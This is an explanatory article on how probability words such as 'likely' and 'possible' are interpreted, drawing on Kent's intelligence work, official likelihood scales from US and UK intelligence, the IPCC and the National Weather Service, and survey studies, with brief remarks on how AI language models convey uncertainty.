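# Communicating probability in words: evidence from weather forecasting and intelligence analysis, and what it means for AI systems

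## Probability words and the problem Sherman Kent found

A verbal probability is a word or phrase that expresses how probable something is, such as "likely", "a slight chance" or "almost certainly not". Weather forecasters, climate scientists and intelligence analysts use such words in their official work, and intelligence analysts call them words of estimative probability. A writer and a reader can agree on a sentence without noticing that they have quite different odds in mind. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who became a senior official of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), described the best-known case of this in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), an essay for the agency's classified journal.

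In March 1951 Kent was deputy head of the CIA's Office of National Estimates. A panel of senior people, the Board of National Estimates, supervised the office, which wrote National Intelligence Estimates. These were forecasts and assessments that gave the government the agreed view of its intelligence agencies. Yugoslavia was an urgent subject because its communist leader, Tito, had split with Moscow in 1948 and the Soviet satellite states on its borders were building up their armies. In the 13 February draft of the CIA's *NIE-29* (1951), the analysts wrote that the possibility of an attack "cannot be overlooked". A week later, in a revised CIA draft, they changed this to "serious possibility". They kept the stronger phrase in the final text of 20 March, writing that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility".

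A few days after the estimate came out, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the Board had had in mind. Kent replied that his own were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board, who had agreed to the same sentence, what odds of an attack they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80, and the highest was 80 to 20.

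This story is weak evidence. Kent published it thirteen years after the event. In a later memoir, which Scoblic quotes in *Beacon and Warning* (2018), a history of Kent's office, Kent says his colleagues wrote down their odds. The essay doesn't mention this, though both accounts give the same spread. The Board had started with only eight members, Kent didn't list their answers, and each man was reconstructing afterwards what he had meant. The story shows that the problem can occur among experts who have worked on a text together, but not how common or how large the problem is.

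The Board members' failure to communicate with one another disturbed Kent most, even more than their failure to communicate with the reader. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate in about five months, and he wondered whether they had really agreed on any of them. On 4 May the office issued the CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951) to thirteen bodies, from the Office of the President to the Munitions Board. The analysts quoted "serious possibility" again and wrote that recent military preparations gave "added emphasis" to the earlier conclusion. A reader would now have put the probability higher than before, whether he had first taken the phrase to mean 30 percent or 70 percent.

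Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, tried to fix the vocabulary. Their first rule was that nobody should modify the word "possible". Kent wrote that in a race with ten horses, it is possible that any of them will win, even the one with three legs, though the odds against that one are overwhelming. "Possible" alone therefore doesn't indicate the odds, while adding "serious" implies odds without stating them. Kent wanted to keep "possible" for important contingencies that were neither certain nor impossible and for which analysts could not honestly give odds. For everything else, he and Foster drew up a table that matched five phrases to numerical ranges, and asked analysts to choose from it.

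### Poets and mathematicians

The proposal split Kent's colleagues. Some pasted the table on their office walls, and a few wanted it inside the back cover of every estimate, but many laughed at it. Foster soon left, and Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and went back to badgering people one at a time. In the essay he called those who, like him, wanted fixed terms "mathematicians" and their opponents "poets", and he admitted that "poet" was not a compliment.

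The poets held that on speculative matters, such as what a foreign leader is thinking, a writer can convey only a general sense, and that artificial definitions give language a "bogus precision" that the evidence does not support. They also found loose phrases useful, as when an analyst writes that Khrushchev "may well" have had some plan in mind because the evidence does not justify "probably" but a bare "may" would not hint that the idea deserves attention. Kent replied that this hint is itself a statement of odds and that the writer is fudging it, and the poets challenged him to write something without fudging.

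The poets' strongest argument was about readers. Kent conceded that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that these readers will be numb to a carefully defined term. "I am not reconciled; I deplore it", he wrote. Much of the dispute depends on whether readers adopt a definition when they are given one, and Kent had no data on that. If they do, the mathematicians' programme is workable. If they keep interpreting the word in their own way, a fixed vocabulary makes the writing more consistent but does not change how readers understand it.

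The five phrases were also too few for readable prose, so writers began using synonyms. As Kent remembered it, General Walter Bedell Smith, the director of the CIA, introduced "we believe" early on in a pencilled revision, and no drafter would tell him that it broke the rules. Combining synonyms caused another problem. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean about 75 percent, then "we believe it likely" should mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent. Kent thought that writers who doubled up in this way wanted to sound modest and almost never meant to lower the odds.

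The mathematicians did not agree among themselves. Photointerpreters, who identify objects in aerial photographs, had defined "possible" to mean more likely than the other functions they had considered, which was roughly what Kent meant by "probable". Military attachés graded incoming reports on a scale with "possibly true" in the middle. An analyst could follow an official definition exactly and still mislead a colleague from another office.

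Kent suspected that some of the resistance had a less respectable motive, which was that vague phrases protect their authors. Phrases such as "it appears" and "this suggests" attribute a judgement to nobody in particular, so nobody in particular can have been wrong. Similar worries persist among analysts. The CIA's review of *War and Chance*, a book by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, mentions the fear that numbers convey false precision and the seldom-voiced fear that they make advisers easier to blame. One of Kent's deputies, R. Jack Smith, objected on aesthetic grounds. Davis's *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis* (2002) recounts his protest that all the "2-to-1" and "50-50" was turning the office into the biggest bookie shop in town. Kent replied that he would rather be a bookie than a [expletive] poet.

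### Likelihood, confidence and calibration

A commuter tells a colleague that she will "probably" be on time tomorrow. The word "probably" is a verbal probability. It expresses a likelihood, which is how probable she judges the event to be. If she expects her train to run late on three mornings in ten, she puts the likelihood of a delay at 30 percent.

Analytic confidence, by contrast, is how sound and stable the basis for that judgement is. Analysts usually rate it high, moderate or low. A visitor who has taken the same train twice might also guess 30 percent. The commuter's estimate is based on ten years of commuting, so one more late train would hardly change it, but it might double the visitor's. They agree on the likelihood but should report different levels of confidence. This distinction is easily lost in ordinary speech because "I'm not very confident" can mean either that the event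 is improbable or that the speaker knows little about it.

Kent's opening example shows how one word can convey both how likely something is and how strong the evidence is. A briefing officer reports that a new airfield is "almost certainly" military, based on strong circumstantial evidence, and that a foreign government will "probably" lengthen the airfield's runways, based on almost no evidence. Kent explained this difference in evidence to his readers at some length, but the officer's audience heard only the two adverbs.

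Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies; meteorologists also call it reliability. If the commuter says "30 percent" on a hundred mornings and the train is late on about thirty of them, she is well calibrated at that level. Checking calibration takes a record of many forecasts with known outcomes. Statisticians often summarise such a record with a measure like the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

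### Weather services, intelligence agencies and climate assessments

Most of what researchers know about verbal probabilities in official use comes from three kinds of institution, which work in very different circumstances. Weather services issue many forecasts. The US National Weather Service issues about 1.5 million forecasts and 50,000 warnings a year, according to NOAA, its parent agency. The outcome of a rain forecast is usually known within a day or two. The general public, pilots, farmers and emergency managers see so many forecasts that they can judge for themselves how often rain follows "a chance of showers".

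Intelligence agencies produce far fewer forecasts of this formal kind, though a single estimate may contain dozens of judgements. Outcomes arrive months or years later, and some never become clear. This matters because people learn to judge well from prompt, unambiguous feedback, according to *Learning and Evaluation* (2011), a chapter of the National Research Council's report on intelligence analysis. The chapter adds that secrecy limits how far agencies can examine their own performance, and that a prediction can change the events it concerns. If the 1951 warning had led Washington to arm Tito, and Moscow had held back for that reason, the absence of an attack would have counted against a forecast that was right when the analysts made it. Vague wording makes the record even harder to check. Scoblic reports that Abbot Smith, who succeeded Kent as head of the office, concluded that a complete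 statistical audit of the estimates was impossible. But the readers are few and senior, and they can ask what a phrase means, as the chairman did.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body, publishes a major climate assessment roughly every six or seven years, in which large teams of scientists weigh the published research. Many statements in these assessments concern the end of the century, so the authors will not live to see the outcome. Others, such as estimates of how much past warming people have caused, have no future outcome to check them against. Governments are the official readers, but journalists and the public also read the conclusions, often in translation, and few of them can contact an author.

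### Where the message goes wrong

Communication about an uncertain event can fail at three points before a reader makes a decision: the forecaster's judgement, the choice of words, and the reader's interpretation. Kent wrote about the last two, the difficulty of choosing a phrase that fits the estimators' meaning and of recovering that meaning from the phrase. The forecaster's judgement can be poor even when the words are well chosen and correctly understood.

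The Yugoslav estimate shows how hard it is to tell these failures apart. No attack came, as Marten van Heuven, a former US intelligence officer for Europe, notes in his introduction to the National Intelligence Council's *Yugoslavia* (2006), a volume of declassified estimates. He adds that the estimate's title refers to the "probability" of an invasion, but its text only to a "possibility". This one case cannot show whether Kent's 65 percent was a bad judgement, because an event with a 65 percent chance fails to happen about one time in three.

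The choice of words failed, since Board members who put the odds at 20 percent and at 80 percent had accepted the same phrase. Kent described a subtler problem with word choice in a footnote. An analyst who sees a 30 percent chance of something dangerous, and accordingly calls it "improbable", will probably sound more dismissive than he means to. Whether the chairman misinterpreted the phrase is less clear. He read it as well below Kent's 65 percent, but if he had asked the member at 20 percent, he might have learned that his reading was correct or even too high.

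Each failure needs a different remedy. Feedback on past forecasts can improve judgement, but it doesn't help a reader who misunderstands "likely". An agreed vocabulary can make writers use words consistently without improving their estimates. The errors can also cancel. For example, a forecaster might overconfidently believe that an event is 90 percent probable and write "likely", which the reader takes to mean 65 percent. If 65 percent is about right, fixing only the wording would leave the reader worse off, because the reader would then take away the forecaster's mistaken 90 percent.

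The same difficulties arise with AI language models, programs that generate text in reply to users. People ask them whether a mole looks dangerous, whether a landlord may keep a deposit, or why a piece of software keeps crashing. Often the answer is uncertain, and the reply conveys this, if at all, mostly in words such as "probably", "it's possible that" or "this is likely due to". Like weather services, the models serve very large numbers of people, but they answer questions on all kinds of subjects, and in many cases nobody records whether the answer was right. A user may come away too sure because the model's underlying estimate was wrong, because the wording did not match the estimate, or because the user misunderstood the wording. The problem matters as much to overseers, the people or bodies who check an AI system's work and decide whether to rely on it. Kent could ask his colleagues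 what odds they had meant. A user can ask a model for a number too, but the model generates that number as it does the rest of its text, and someone still has to test whether it is informative.

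## The official likelihood scales compared

Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary, but several institutions have since published standard likelihood scales, which are lists of verbal probabilities with a numerical range for each. The scales share many words but often attach different numbers to them.

US intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick. Its current text is in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets common standards for British analysts. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines seven main likelihood terms.

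The National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, explains the rain terms below to users of its local forecasts. They express the probability of precipitation, which is the chance of a measurable amount of rain or melted snow at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period. Kent's essay gave each of its phrases a midpoint and a margin, such as 75 percent "give or take about 12%" for "probable", or 63 to 87 percent.

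The rows run from the least to the most probable term. Terms in the same row have roughly the same rank on their scales, but they don't always cover the same probabilities.

| Kent (1964) | US Directive 203 | UK Yardstick | IPCC | US rain forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| impossibility: 0% | almost no chance / remote: 1–5% | remote chance: above 0% to about 5% | exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | no term: 0% |
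| almost certainly not: 2–12% | very unlikely / highly improbable: 5–20% | highly unlikely: about 10–20% | very unlikely: 0–10% | "isolated" or no term: 10% |
| probably not: 20–40% | unlikely / improbable: 20–45% | unlikely: about 25–35% | unlikely: 0–33% | slight chance: 20% |
| chances about even: 40–60% | roughly even chance / roughly even odds: 45–55% | realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | about as likely as not: 33–66% | chance: 30–50% |
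| probable: 63–87% | likely / probable: 55–80% | likely or probable: about 55–75% | likely: 66–100% | likely: 60–70% |
| almost certain: 87–99% | very likely / highly probable: 80–95% | highly likely: about 80–90% | very likely: 90–100% | rain forecast without a qualifier: 80–100% |
| certainty: 100% | almost certain / nearly certain: 95–99% | almost certain: about 95% to under 100% | virtually certain: 99–100% | |

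IPCC authors may use three extra terms: "extremely likely" (95–100 percent), "more likely than not" (above 50 percent) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5 percent).

All five scales have "likely" or "probable" in the fifth row, but the ranges overlap only from about 66 to 70 percent. An IPCC author would have to use a different term for a 60 percent chance, and an intelligence analyst in Washington or London would have to use one for an 85 percent chance.

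### Which versions are current

James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, on 2 January 2015 to replace a 2007 version. By May 2025 ODNI had made two technical amendments, neither of which changed the likelihood table. One made the Analytic Ombuds, who deals with analysts' concerns about bias and politicisation, an independent post. The other requires agency heads to train analysts in the standards every year.

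The IPCC is now writing its Seventh Assessment Report, which it plans to complete by late 2029. Its authors appear to be using the 2010 guidance. A February 2026 paper for two IPCC workshops, *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), still cites the 2010 note as the source of the panel's confidence statements. Skea chairs the IPCC, but the panel has not endorsed the paper. A month later, the co-chairs of the working group on climate impacts wrote in *Report by the Working Group II* (IPCC, 2026) that they had held training for authors on uncertainty language. They mentioned no new guidance.

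The IPCC could still issue new guidance on uncertainty. The February workshops aimed in part to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen the panel's uncertainty assessments. But drafting is well under way. The IPCC (2026) scheduled the first outside expert review of the physical science report for August to October, and a new scale would now mean authors had to recheck findings they have already rated.

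*Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) pointed out that the IPCC had not revised the framework since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report. Some current work aims to apply the existing guidance better. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use it when judging whether climate policies work. Michael Mastrandrea, the first author of the 2010 note, is a co-author.

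### Where each scale draws its lines

Adjacent ranges in Directive 203 share endpoints, so every estimate from 1 to 99 percent has a term, but an estimate on a boundary has two. An event with a 20 percent chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely", and ODNI gives no rule for choosing between them. The boundaries are 5, 20, 45, 55, 80 and 95 percent, all round numbers that an analyst might well pick.

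Directive 203 also has two rows of synonyms, one built mostly on "likely" and the other on "probable". Analysts must use one of the two sets. ODNI strongly encourages them not to mix the rows, and a product that mixes them must carry a disclaimer saying that the paired terms mean the same probability. ODNI doesn't explain this rule, but a reader who sees "likely" in one paragraph and "probable" in the next may reasonably look for a difference. Since analysts are supposed to stay in one row throughout a document, they get little of the variety that Kent's drafters wanted.

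The UK ranges have gaps of about five points between them, which add up to about 30 of the scale's 100 points. PHIA doesn't explain the gaps either. They remove the boundary problem for analysts who estimate in steps of five, because every multiple of five from 5 to 95 percent except 50 has exactly one UK term. "Realistic possibility" stops just short of 50 percent and "likely" starts at about 55, so there is no approved phrase for an even chance. However, PHIA's common analytical standards (2025) allow other probability terms as long as the analyst states and explains what they mean.

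The IPCC's ranges are nested. "Likely" covers 66 to 100 percent, which includes all of "very likely", which in turn includes all of "virtually certain". Each of these terms therefore sets only a minimum, so an outcome with a probability of 95 percent is both "likely" and "very likely". This suits a team whose evidence shows that a probability is at least two in three but not how much higher it might be. Under Directive 203, the same team would have to choose between "likely", which stops at 80 percent, and "very likely", which starts there.

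Because the ranges are nested, a reader who sees only "likely" can't tell whether the authors meant 70 or 97 percent. Mastrandrea and colleagues partly address this by asking authors to choose the wording that conveys the most information, so a team that can support "very likely" should not settle for "likely". They also describe the boundaries as "fuzzy", so an estimate of 65 percent, one point below the boundary, can still be called "likely".

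Rain probabilities are given in steps of ten, so no forecast falls into the gaps in that column. The Weather Service has a parallel set of terms for how much of the area the rain will cover. At 30 to 50 percent, a forecaster can write "a chance of showers" or "scattered showers". Both can fit the same probability, because if showers are certain to cross 40 percent of an area and every point in it is equally exposed, each point has a 40 percent chance of getting wet. From 80 percent upwards, the forecaster drops the expression of uncertainty, so a forecast of "rain" may mean that rain is certain or that there is a one in five chance of staying dry.

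The two intelligence scales leave out 0 and 100 percent. PHIA explains in general terms that analysts try to resolve uncertainty but "cannot fully eliminate it", since their information is often incomplete, conflicting or unreliable. Bayes' rule provides another argument against the two extremes, though neither agency makes it. Under this rule, the odds of an event after new evidence are the odds before it multiplied by how many times more probable that evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. Odds that start at zero therefore stay at zero however strong the evidence, so an analyst who gave an invasion zero probability would have to keep that estimate even after seeing tanks cross the border.

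The scales have different endpoints, however. In Britain, a one-in-a-thousand chance is a "remote chance", because the range for that term starts just above zero. Directive 203 starts at 1 percent, so it has no term for a chance that small. This hardly matters for most subjects, but for a nuclear accident the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand may be what matters most. The IPCC would call both "exceptionally unlikely". Its ranges include 0 and 100 percent, and it allows writers to state a finding as fact where the evidence is overwhelming.

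### A 40 percent estimate on each scale

The official scales use different words for a 40 percent chance. An American intelligence analyst following Directive 203 would call the event "unlikely", the term for 20 to 45 percent. A British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", an IPCC author would write "about as likely as not", and a US weather forecaster would write "a chance of rain". On Kent's table, 40 percent is the boundary between "probably not" and "chances about even".

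All four have followed their instructions, but "unlikely" leads a reader to expect that the event will not happen, while "realistic possibility" draws attention to the chance that it will.

The reader has to convert the word back to a number and can recover only a range. "Realistic possibility" narrows the estimate to a range of about 10 percentage points, "chance" to 20, "unlikely" in Directive 203 to 25 and "about as likely as not" to 33. Even this requires the reader to use the right table. A British official who reads the American "unlikely" with the Yardstick in mind will take it to mean about 25 to 35 percent, and a climate scientist will take it to mean 33 percent at most. Neither range contains the 40 percent that the analyst meant. An American who reads "realistic possibility" in a British assessment has to guess its meaning, because the term does not appear in Directive 203. PHIA's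 standards describe the customers for British assessments as "UK or allied", so readers may well meet both vocabularies.

The British analyst can also choose whether to describe the chance that an event happens or the chance that it doesn't. If a coup has a 40 percent chance of happening, it has a 60 percent chance of not happening, which is "likely" on the Yardstick. She can therefore comply by writing either that a coup is a realistic possibility or that the government will likely survive. Directive 203's ranges are symmetrical around 50 percent, so the two versions match, with a coup "unlikely" and its absence "likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues knew that framing affects how people interpret a statement, and they suggested that authors consider giving both sides, such as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving.

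### Keeping confidence apart from likelihood

The intelligence agencies and the IPCC now rate analytic confidence separately from likelihood, in different ways, so that readers can tell strong evidence from weak. The terms for rain in weather forecasts have no confidence rating.

British analysts choose between high, moderate and low with an evaluation tool that has three criteria:

- Information Base covers the information and sources behind the assessment.
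- Analytical Rigour covers how the analysts examined that information.
- Complexity and Volatility covers the subject itself, including how quickly the situation is changing.

Under the last criterion, even excellent sources and careful work may not result in a high rating. For example, accurate reports from inside a cabinet that changes its mind every week may still be a poor basis for a forecast about next month.

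Analysts add a short statement to the rating, in which they name the source of the remaining uncertainty, describe its effect and, where appropriate, explain how they could increase their confidence. Under this system, Kent's officer would have reported that the airfield was almost certainly military and that the longer runways were likely, and would then have had to state low confidence about the runways and give the reason. The statement is probably more useful than the rating, since a minister learns only to be careful from the words "low confidence". If the statement adds that the judgement depends on a single defector, the minister can ask whether anybody has a second source.

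ODNI similarly bases confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analysts' understanding of the topic. Directive 203 does not define levels of confidence the way it defines likelihood terms, and it mentions "high confidence" only as an example. It does forbid analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks this rule. The analyst should write that an attack is unlikely, and then, in a new sentence, that confidence in this judgement is high because several independent sources agree.

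ODNI says it separates likelihood and confidence ratings "to avoid confusion", presumably between an improbable event and thin evidence. Putting the two ratings in separate sentences does not guarantee that readers will distinguish them, and whether they do is a question for experiments.

For each key finding, IPCC author teams first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate the agreement as low, medium or high, which gives nine possible combinations. They then assign one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Confidence increases with stronger evidence and greater agreement, but no formula determines it, and two teams could assign different levels to the same combination.

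The position on the grid also determines what IPCC teams may write. With robust evidence and high agreement, they give a confidence level or a probability. With only one of the two, they do so if they can, and otherwise report the ratings, such as "robust evidence, medium agreement". With limited evidence and low agreement, they report only the ratings. A team that knows very little is therefore not supposed to give a likelihood, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn specifically against using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. A British analyst who knows as little can still write "realistic possibility" and add that confidence is low.

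IPCC authors may leave out the confidence level when it is high or very high. Readers could easily miss that "likely" on its own therefore describes the evidence as well as the odds, since it implies at least high confidence. In an intelligence report, the word alone doesn't imply any particular level of confidence.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also insisted that nobody should read confidence as a probability. The IPCC's 2005 guidance had attached numbers to the confidence levels, so the panel had numerical scales for both confidence and likelihood, which are hard to tell apart. The 2010 note kept the names of the confidence levels but removed the numbers.

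The note also suggests asking each author to write down an individual assessment before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. If Kent's Board had done this, its members would have discovered their disagreement over the Yugoslav estimate while they could still change the text.

IPCC authors face far more papers than they can read, so whether a language model could assign these ratings is already a practical question for them. Skea and colleagues list this among the tasks that AI cannot do. They argue that it requires human judgement and expert knowledge that may be unpublished, and that general-purpose language models tend towards overconfidence. Under the guidance for the panel's current special report on cities, authors also should not use AI to draw scientific conclusions.

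### Why words, and how many

Every term has a numerical range, so analysts could give a number instead. PHIA's official reason for using words is that most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent might lead readers to treat them as "overly precise". Kent's poets made a similar complaint about "bogus precision", though they would have disliked PHIA's use of it to justify a fixed vocabulary. PHIA also uses the Yardstick to steer analysts away from sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which imply a judgement without making clear what it is.

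The argument works better against single figures than against numbers in general. An analyst who wrote "about 55 to 75 percent" would claim no more precision than one who wrote "likely", and the reader would not need the table to interpret it. In their guidance for the IPCC, Mastrandrea and colleagues take the opposite view and prefer a probability range or a full distribution, without the verbal terms, where there is enough information. Part of the disagreement arises because climate scientists often have model results and long series of measurements to calculate from. But IPCC probabilities may also come from expert judgement, and Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer numbers there too when the information is good enough.

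PHIA also says that a Yardstick "ensures that readers understand a judgement as the analyst intends". Supporting that claim requires evidence of how readers interpret such judgements.

A former US intelligence analyst argues that the American scale has too many steps. The analyst's opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, proposes cutting the seven categories to four. One of these is "possible", for 30 to 50 percent, so the 40 percent estimate would get yet another name. The word is an unfortunate choice because Kent wanted to keep "possible" free of odds.

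The analyst argues that four categories would be easier to use, that colleagues would therefore use them more often, and that the results would be more accurate. The argument about ease has some force. The analyst remembers debates over "likely" versus "very likely" when "likely" would have been enough for the customer. But the piece is wrong to complain that Directive 203 makes analysts judge probabilities in steps of five points. Only the two categories at the ends are that narrow. "Unlikely" and "likely" each span 25 points, so nobody has to decide between 60 and 65 percent.

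The claim about accuracy is weaker. Wider categories make it easier to be right, but only because they are less precise; a forecast of "between 0 and 100 percent" is always right. Directive 203 divides 98 percentage points among seven terms, an average of 14 points each, and four terms would average about 25. The writer deliberately did not show the draft to any current or former analysts, and offers it as a starting point for debate. Merging "likely" and "very likely" would discard information if analysts can in practice tell a 70 percent event from a 90 percent one, but not if they can't. Only comparing their past forecasts with what happened can settle whether they can.

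## Surveys of what people take the words to mean

PHIA's claim that a Yardstick makes readers understand a judgement as the analyst intends depends partly on what the words already mean to those readers. Researchers have mostly studied this with surveys. In the basic method, respondents write a percentage beside each phrase in a list, or the lowest and highest percentages the phrase could cover. The researcher then calculates the typical answer for each phrase and how much the answers vary.

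In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark surveyed 240 US intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts gave each of 41 expressions a value from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, or marked "Not Applicable" if they thought no number fit. The policy officers answered a simplified version. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70 percent of respondents came within 10 points of the most common answer and fewer than 20 percent marked "Not Applicable". Sixteen of the 41 expressions met this standard.

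| Phrase | Analysts: most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it | Policy officers: most common answer | Policy officers within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certainly | 90% | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| probably | 75% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| likely | 70% | 83% | – | – |
| serious possibility | 60% | 49% | 70% | 55% |
| possibly | 50% | 53% | 50% | 51% |
| unlikely | 20% | 80% | 20% | 79% |

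The analysts disagreed widely about "serious possibility", the phrase that had divided Kent's colleagues in 1951. Their answers had two peaks, and on Wark's graph most of them fall between 25 and 95 percent. Kent had reconstructed his colleagues' disagreement long after the event, but the survey collected written answers and found about as much disagreement. The analysts also disagreed about "we believe", which General Smith had contributed. Policy officers tended to read strong phrases as weaker than analysts did. For example, "highly likely" most often meant 90 percent to an analyst and 80 percent to a policy officer.

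Only one of the 303 respondents rejected numbers for every expression, and Wark concluded that the vast majority of the intelligence community thought it legitimate to treat such words as quantities. But he admitted that people who disliked numerical definitions had probably not bothered to return the form, so the data may leave out the people Kent called poets.

### What stays the same from one survey to the next

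People outside Washington give similar typical answers. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) tabulated the average probabilities people assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies. The respondents were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies, even though the questions, instructions and contexts differed. Mosteller and Youtz thought this consistency made the expressions suitable for a codified scale.

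They also found that adding "very" roughly halves the distance to the nearer end of the scale. If "likely" means 70 percent, which is 30 points short of certainty, "very likely" should mean about 85 percent, which is 15 points short. If "unlikely" means 20 percent, "very unlikely" should mean about 10 percent. Both results fall within the ranges that Directive 203 gives for those terms.

Surveys agree more on how the phrases rank than on the numbers people assign to them. *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, by Kong, Barnett and Mosteller, compared its averages for seven expressions with those from an earlier study and found the same order but different values.

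Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, asked about the phrases in three ways and got highly consistent results. Phrases built on "likely" meant the same numerically as those built on "probable", which supports ODNI's decision to list them as pairs. However, most positive phrases were closer to 50 percent than their negative counterparts. Wark's figures fit this, since his analysts put "likely" 20 points above an even chance and "unlikely" 30 points below it. Directive 203 places the two words equally far from 50 percent. An analyst who follows it can call a 40 percent chance "unlikely", but about four in five of Wark's respondents would have taken that to mean between 10 and 30 percent.

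Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, pooled the results of 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 in a meta-analysis. They kept the 35 phrases for which they had at least four sets of answers. The average probabilities people gave for these phrases were spread fairly evenly from 7 percent for "impossible" to 95 percent for "definite", and Vogel and colleagues called this a common consensus across studies.

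Vogel and colleagues pooled studies that used medical questions, gambling questions and words without any context. For 29 of the 35 phrases, the studies differed from one another by more than chance would explain, which Vogel and colleagues acknowledged as a major limitation. Even "impossible" has no settled average. Mosteller and Youtz put it at 1 percent, but nobody can answer below zero, so a few odd answers are enough to pull the average up.

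### Why a stable average does not protect a single reader

Vogel and colleagues put the average for "perhaps" at 50 percent, with a standard error of about 4 points. The standard error measures the precision of that average, and an individual reader may be much more than 4 points away from 50. Surveying more people would reduce the standard error but not the disagreement among them.

In Wark's survey, one analyst in six placed "likely" outside the range from 60 to 80 percent, one in five placed "unlikely" outside 10 to 30 percent, and almost half placed "possibly" outside 40 to 60 percent. Vogel and colleagues cite earlier research in which answers for "likely" ran from 50 to 95 percent.

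Even readers whom a survey counts as agreeing on a word's meaning can disagree about what to do. Suppose two officials would each evacuate a valley if the chance of a dam failing were above 25 percent, and both read that a failure is "unlikely". If one takes this to mean 10 percent and the other 30 percent, only the second will order an evacuation, though Wark would have counted both as agreeing with the most common answer.

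*Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of a CIA book by the former analyst Richards Heuer, reproduces a well-known chart of how 23 NATO officers interpreted verbal probabilities. The officers, who were used to reading intelligence reports, saw a series of sentences that were identical except for the verbal probability. They gave the percentage they would attribute to each sentence if they read it in a report. Each dot on the chart is one officer's answer, and grey bands mark the ranges that Kent had proposed. The officers broadly agreed about "better than even", but their answers for the other phrases were widely scattered, and many fell outside Kent's bands even though the officers knew his scale. Twenty-three people are too few to estimate how common any interpretation is, and the sentences were about a Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, on which NATO officers presumably had views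 of their own. But the officers were the kind of readers analysts write for, and sharing a profession had not led them to interpret the phrases the same way.

Heuer's chapter describes a case much like Kent's. An analyst wrote that a ceasefire "could be broken within a week" and later explained that he meant a chance of about 30 percent. A colleague who had helped him prepare the article thought the chance was about 80 percent, though until then both had believed they agreed.

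People can also seem to disagree when their estimates are close. Heuer argued for months with a colleague about whether an important source was genuine. Heuer said the source was probably genuine, and the colleague said he was probably under hostile control. When Heuer finally asked for a number, the colleague said at least 51 percent. Heuer's own figure for the opposite view was also at least 51 percent, and both had been close to even odds.

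### Why "possible" splits readers

Mosteller and Youtz found modest variation in general, but "possible" had distinctly different meanings for different people. This matters outside intelligence work because the US Environmental Protection Agency and the International Agency for Research on Cancer label chemicals as "probable" or "possible" human carcinogens without giving either word a number.

Spedden and Ryan (1992), in *Probabilistic Connotations of Carcinogen Hazard Classifications*, asked 76 graduate students of health management to rate chemicals described as "possible" or "probable" carcinogens from 0 percent (definitely do not cause cancer in humans) to 100 percent (definitely do). The average for "possible" was 43 percent, but only three students answered between 31 and 49 percent. The most common answer was 50 percent, and the rest were widely scattered. Eleven students rated "probable"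 no higher than "possible".

Part of the explanation is that the word has a literal meaning and a looser one. Taken literally, it covers nearly every probability, even that of Kent's three-legged horse. Some readers choose a low number, perhaps because they assume a writer who thought the event at all probable would have said so. Others take the word to mean something close to an even chance. Spedden and Ryan suggest that still others start from 50 percent because that number comes easily to mind when a word is obscure.

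Wark's method blurred the difference between the last two groups. When a respondent marked several figures, Wark recorded only their mean, so someone who thought "possibly" could mean anything from 10 to 90 percent was recorded as 50 percent, just like someone who took it to mean even odds. The National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006), a report on uncertainty in weather and climate forecasts, warned that some users will inevitably misinterpret "possible". More than 80 percent of Wark's respondents gave "possibly" a number, so writers who follow Kent and use the word without implying any odds cannot count on readers to understand it that way.

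### Membership functions

A single percentage doesn't show how vague a word is to the person who gives it. A range does, but it treats every value inside it as fitting the word equally well. In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) used a more detailed measure, the membership function, which scores how well a phrase fits each probability from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

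To find these scores, Wallsten and colleagues showed people pairs of spinners, wheels with a sector whose size represents a probability. The participants judged which spinner a phrase described better, and by how much. The scores predicted how the same people chose between two phrases in a separate task, where they saw only one spinner.

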